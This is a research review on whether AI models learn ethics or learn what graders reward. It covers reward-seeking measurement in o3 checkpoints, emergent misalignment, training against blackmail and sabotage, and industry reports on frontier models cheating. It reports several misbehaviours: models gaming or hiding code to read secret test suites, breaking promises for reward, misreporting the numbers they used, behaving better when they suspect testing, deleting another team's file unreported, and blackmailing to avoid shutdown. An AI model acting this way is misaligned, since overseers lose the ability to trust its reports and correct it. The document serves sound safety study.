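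Adding up points works less well for moral judgement. A typical rubric has 23 criteria, with weights that total about 52, ignoring minus signs. One critically harmful piece of advice lowers the score by about 6% of the possible range, the same as failing to mention one critically important consideration. A thorough answer can recommend something terrible and still score well, as the answer that pressures the patient does. If good points elsewhere should not make up for moral faults, those faults need a gate or a separate score.

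*MoReBench* is a test, but using its criteria as a training reward would probably encourage the padding seen with medical rubrics. Even without such training, the largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families where the study compared sizes. Smaller models probably scored higher because they wrote longer reasoning, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. A model trained on the unadjusted score could learn to list every person affected by a decision without weighing their interests any better.

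## Whether models learn the ethics or learn what the grader rewards

A model that scores well for honesty may value honesty, or it may have learned to be honest only when a grader rewards it. The ethics score cannot distinguish the two, because the answers are the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. The answers differ when no grader is present or when the grader rewards something else, such as padding, which rubrics often reward.

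In July 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to measure the difference between learning the ethics and learning what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and recorded how the models' behaviour changed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic test or a monitor that watches a deployed model.

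Reward-seeking is not the same as reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination. Meinke supervised the study.

| | Thinks about what scores well | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | Special-cases the tests after concluding that this would score higher | An agent in a boat game spins in circles for points, with no concept of reward |
| Does not cheat | Leaves the tests alone because a grader would probably notice | Solves the task as intended |

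The model at the bottom left would get a perfect ethics score. It would also start cheating if it concluded that nobody was checking.

### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the difference between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. Another model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

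They therefore trained the belief into the model using documents set in a world where the belief is true. A language model wrote about 4,600 of these documents for each belief, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe what a grader or a developer wants but never how AI models respond, so the trained model has no behaviour to copy.

A model's belief about what graders reward is, on its own, weak evidence of why its behavior changes. If a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts to write more of them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must agree.

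The final method sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style f and the developer wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in style f, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of programs and the second in 30%. The gap is +40 points, which would suggest that the model follows the grader. If the documents had only drawn attention to comprehensions, both copies might use them in 80% of programs, and the gap would be zero. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap.

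For most comparisons, the study converts each rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting, because a style that a model already uses 95% of the time can rise by only five percentage points.

### Checks on models with known aims

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the grader scored 81 points higher than the user on comprehensions.

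On three other coding tests, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean toward graders. Their explanation is plausible, because the version still moved toward users compared with the original. This makes a gap's change from the original model more trustworthy than its absolute size.

Another check used two models that Redwood Research, a separate safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. In the gpt-oss-120b version, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points on comprehensions, against 33 for the original. In the Kimi K2.5 version, it was 15 points, against 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. From training the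 two models, Redwood also had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b version had learned the cheating more thoroughly.

### Grader-following grew during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not give rates for the released o3.

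The study compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding-style issues and two directions. The copies then worked through 14 kinds of coding task.

Averaged over all 14, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between those other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises, but smaller and partly uncertain on two other tests.

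The same pattern could appear if a model always leaned toward graders but recalled the documents better later in training. Its grader gaps would then grow while the others stayed near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, such as longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the rise.

The same checkpoints sometimes stated their reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a case in which a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late checkpoints discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

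### A promise kept when the grader rewards honesty

Coding style has no moral weight, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. In the test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that the task cannot be finished without that tool. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise.

| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
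|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise less often in the second row, whereas a model that followed its developer would have broken it more often there. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

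The documents in the 87% condition did not teach the late checkpoint to lie, since it broke the promise about that often before it saw any documents. In the other condition, the rate fell to 9%. That copy had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished by any means, so it seems to have kept its word largely because it expected the grader to reward honesty, though it would look honest on an ordinary ethics test.

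Both conditions lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, probably because training on documents about honesty makes honesty more salient to the model, regardless of who the documents say wants it. Comparing the two copies accounts for this effect, since their training documents mentioned honesty equally often.

The evidence on training is also limited, since it comes from a single run of one model family and most of the tasks were short. Training on documents also produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times before the method worked, so a gap near zero on an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that it failed to learn from the documents.

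Safety training might remove a model's tendency to seek reward, or it might only hide it. If a reward-seeking model is penalised for breaking promises, it may learn only that graders dislike broken promises in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

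The task score can also shape how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without warning the user. The model then gave some harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. This wider change did not appear in a control experiment where the user asked for the flawed code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so what the model learned seems to depend on what supplying the code meant in context.

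This matters for any task score that a model can earn by cheating. A coding reward that accepts code written to special-case the tests also trains the model on thousands of small deceptions, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misconduct can spread from such cheating to other behavior. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, much as the security class made the flawed code acceptable. According to Højmark and colleagues, this helps but does not reliably prevent bad conduct elsewhere.

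Emergent misalignment, in which training makes a model's character worse, should show up in ordinary conversation, and a separate ethics test has a fair chance of catching it. A model that seeks reward, however, may do harm only where harm is rewarded. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a model trained in environments where it could cheat took seriously harmful actions for reward in simulated tests but looked aligned where no grader was apparent.

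### Training on reasons as well as actions

Better training data may instead improve conduct broadly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, without tools or independent action.

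The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions only | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
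| The same, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The method in the second row is similar to a simple conduct flag. A judge model kept only transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong, whatever its reasons, and many of those answers ignored the opportunity to misbehave. Selecting transcripts by their score from Anthropic's own preference model worked even less well. For the third row, the researchers had the model write answers under extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The resulting answers explained why the assistant would not act badly.

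The last row is the most informative because its examples differ most from the test. In them, a user asks for advice about a situation in which breaking a rule would help the user, and the assistant replies thoughtfully but never faces a dilemma of its own. This set also gave the best overall result on a broader automatic check for misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

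Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparisons support this but do not separate the effect of the reasons from that of other improvements in the answers. In making the advice set, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. Misbehaviour was 19% without that step, but the rewriting could have improved the judgement in the replies as well as the explanations.

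In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though few of these documents resembled the test. In a smaller model, the improvement also persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which makes it less likely that the documents taught only a superficial habit.

Direct rewards for good conduct can generalise too, at least in some models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic situations. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, improved in subject areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests. Two other models gained much less, which the researchers attribute to the quality of their data and to how little room newer models had to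 improve.

These results do not show what the models learned. The tests in *Teaching Claude Why* show what a model did in a dilemma, not whether it would have acted differently if it had believed that a grader would reward the blackmail. Højmark and colleagues' method could answer that, but they applied it to o3 checkpoints that had not had such training. Kutasov and colleagues write that they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

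### Measuring which pressures spread a trait

A trait can spread in training although no score rewards it, if it tends to accompany answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that does not, and let m be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. If p is the share of answers with the trait, then

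change in p = Cov(m, s),

where Cov is the covariance across answers.

Suppose a model mentions its grader in 20% of attempts. Those attempts succeed 90% of the time and the others 60%, so the overall success rate is 66%. If an update reweights answers in proportion to their reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the share that mentions the grader rises to 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%, even though the reward depends only on success. In a simulation with GRPO, the equation closely tracked how such a trait spread. The equation also implies that a trait cannot spread if no answer displays it, however useful it would be.

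In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a related method, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The method is a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to find the cause of a bad trait during training, so that developers can change the reward or environment responsible.

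Separate scores should make this kind of analysis more useful. For a small update on the weighted sum of the task and ethics scores, T + w × E, the pressure on a trait is roughly proportional to Cov(T, s) + w × Cov(E, s), where s measures the trait. If thinking about the grader has a covariance of 0.04 with the task score and 0.02 with the ethics score, and w is 0.5, the total is 0.05, four-fifths of it from the task score. The developer would then look first for flaws in the tests. A developer with only the combined score would see the 0.05 but couldn't tell how much came from each score.

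### Do separate scores teach a model to tell graders apart?

The case for scoring task correctness and ethical quality separately is strongest when the two conflict, as in the promise test. Breaking the promise earns a high task score and a low ethics score, and keeping it earns the reverse. A developer who records both scores can see how often they conflict and which one the model follows.

A separate ethics grader may give the model a second set of preferences to learn. Each update reaches the model as one signal, but the model can still learn which prompts go with which reward. When training R1, DeepSeek scored responses to each general prompt for either helpfulness or safety, and Meta tagged risky prompts when training Llama 2. If the ethics score counts mainly on prompts that look like safety tests, a model can score well by behaving ethically on those prompts and doing whatever is rewarded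 on the rest. Scoring conduct on ordinary coding and office tasks as well removes that cue.

Scoring ethics separately does not remove the incentive to predict graders. *Physics of RL*, a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there. In the model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. By that logic, adding ethics tasks with their own judges could encourage the reward-seeking they are meant to prevent. But the model is highly simplified, and Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved conduct on their tests.

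Separate ethics scoring cannot be the main cause of reward-seeking, since reward-seeking rose in an o3 run that had no safety training. None of these studies compared a model trained on separate scores with one trained on a single score, so the size of any added effect is unknown. The evidence is stronger for a danger in how developers use the second score. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising flagged cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. An ethics score that developers keep out of training does not create that pressure, although a model that recognises the test can still behave well just for the test.

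### How often frontier models cheat

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In June, the evaluation group METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup (Højmark et al.). That model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite.

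Results from December look much better for some developers. The security company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives these rates:

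| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is less than one scenario in 25, so it is weak evidence of which company's models are more honest. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to dismiss.

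A low cheating rate may still depend on whether the model suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, well above their rates in Gray Swan's test.

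The author calls these findings very tentative, and the sentence was added to only one environment. The sentence may also have served as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, which a well-meaning model would respect. Still, the drop in cheating is what one would expect from a model that behaves better when it thinks someone is grading its conduct. Some of the remaining cheating was also harder to spot. Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first took several flagged runs for grader errors, but then found that the numbers the model claimed to have used differed from those in its code.
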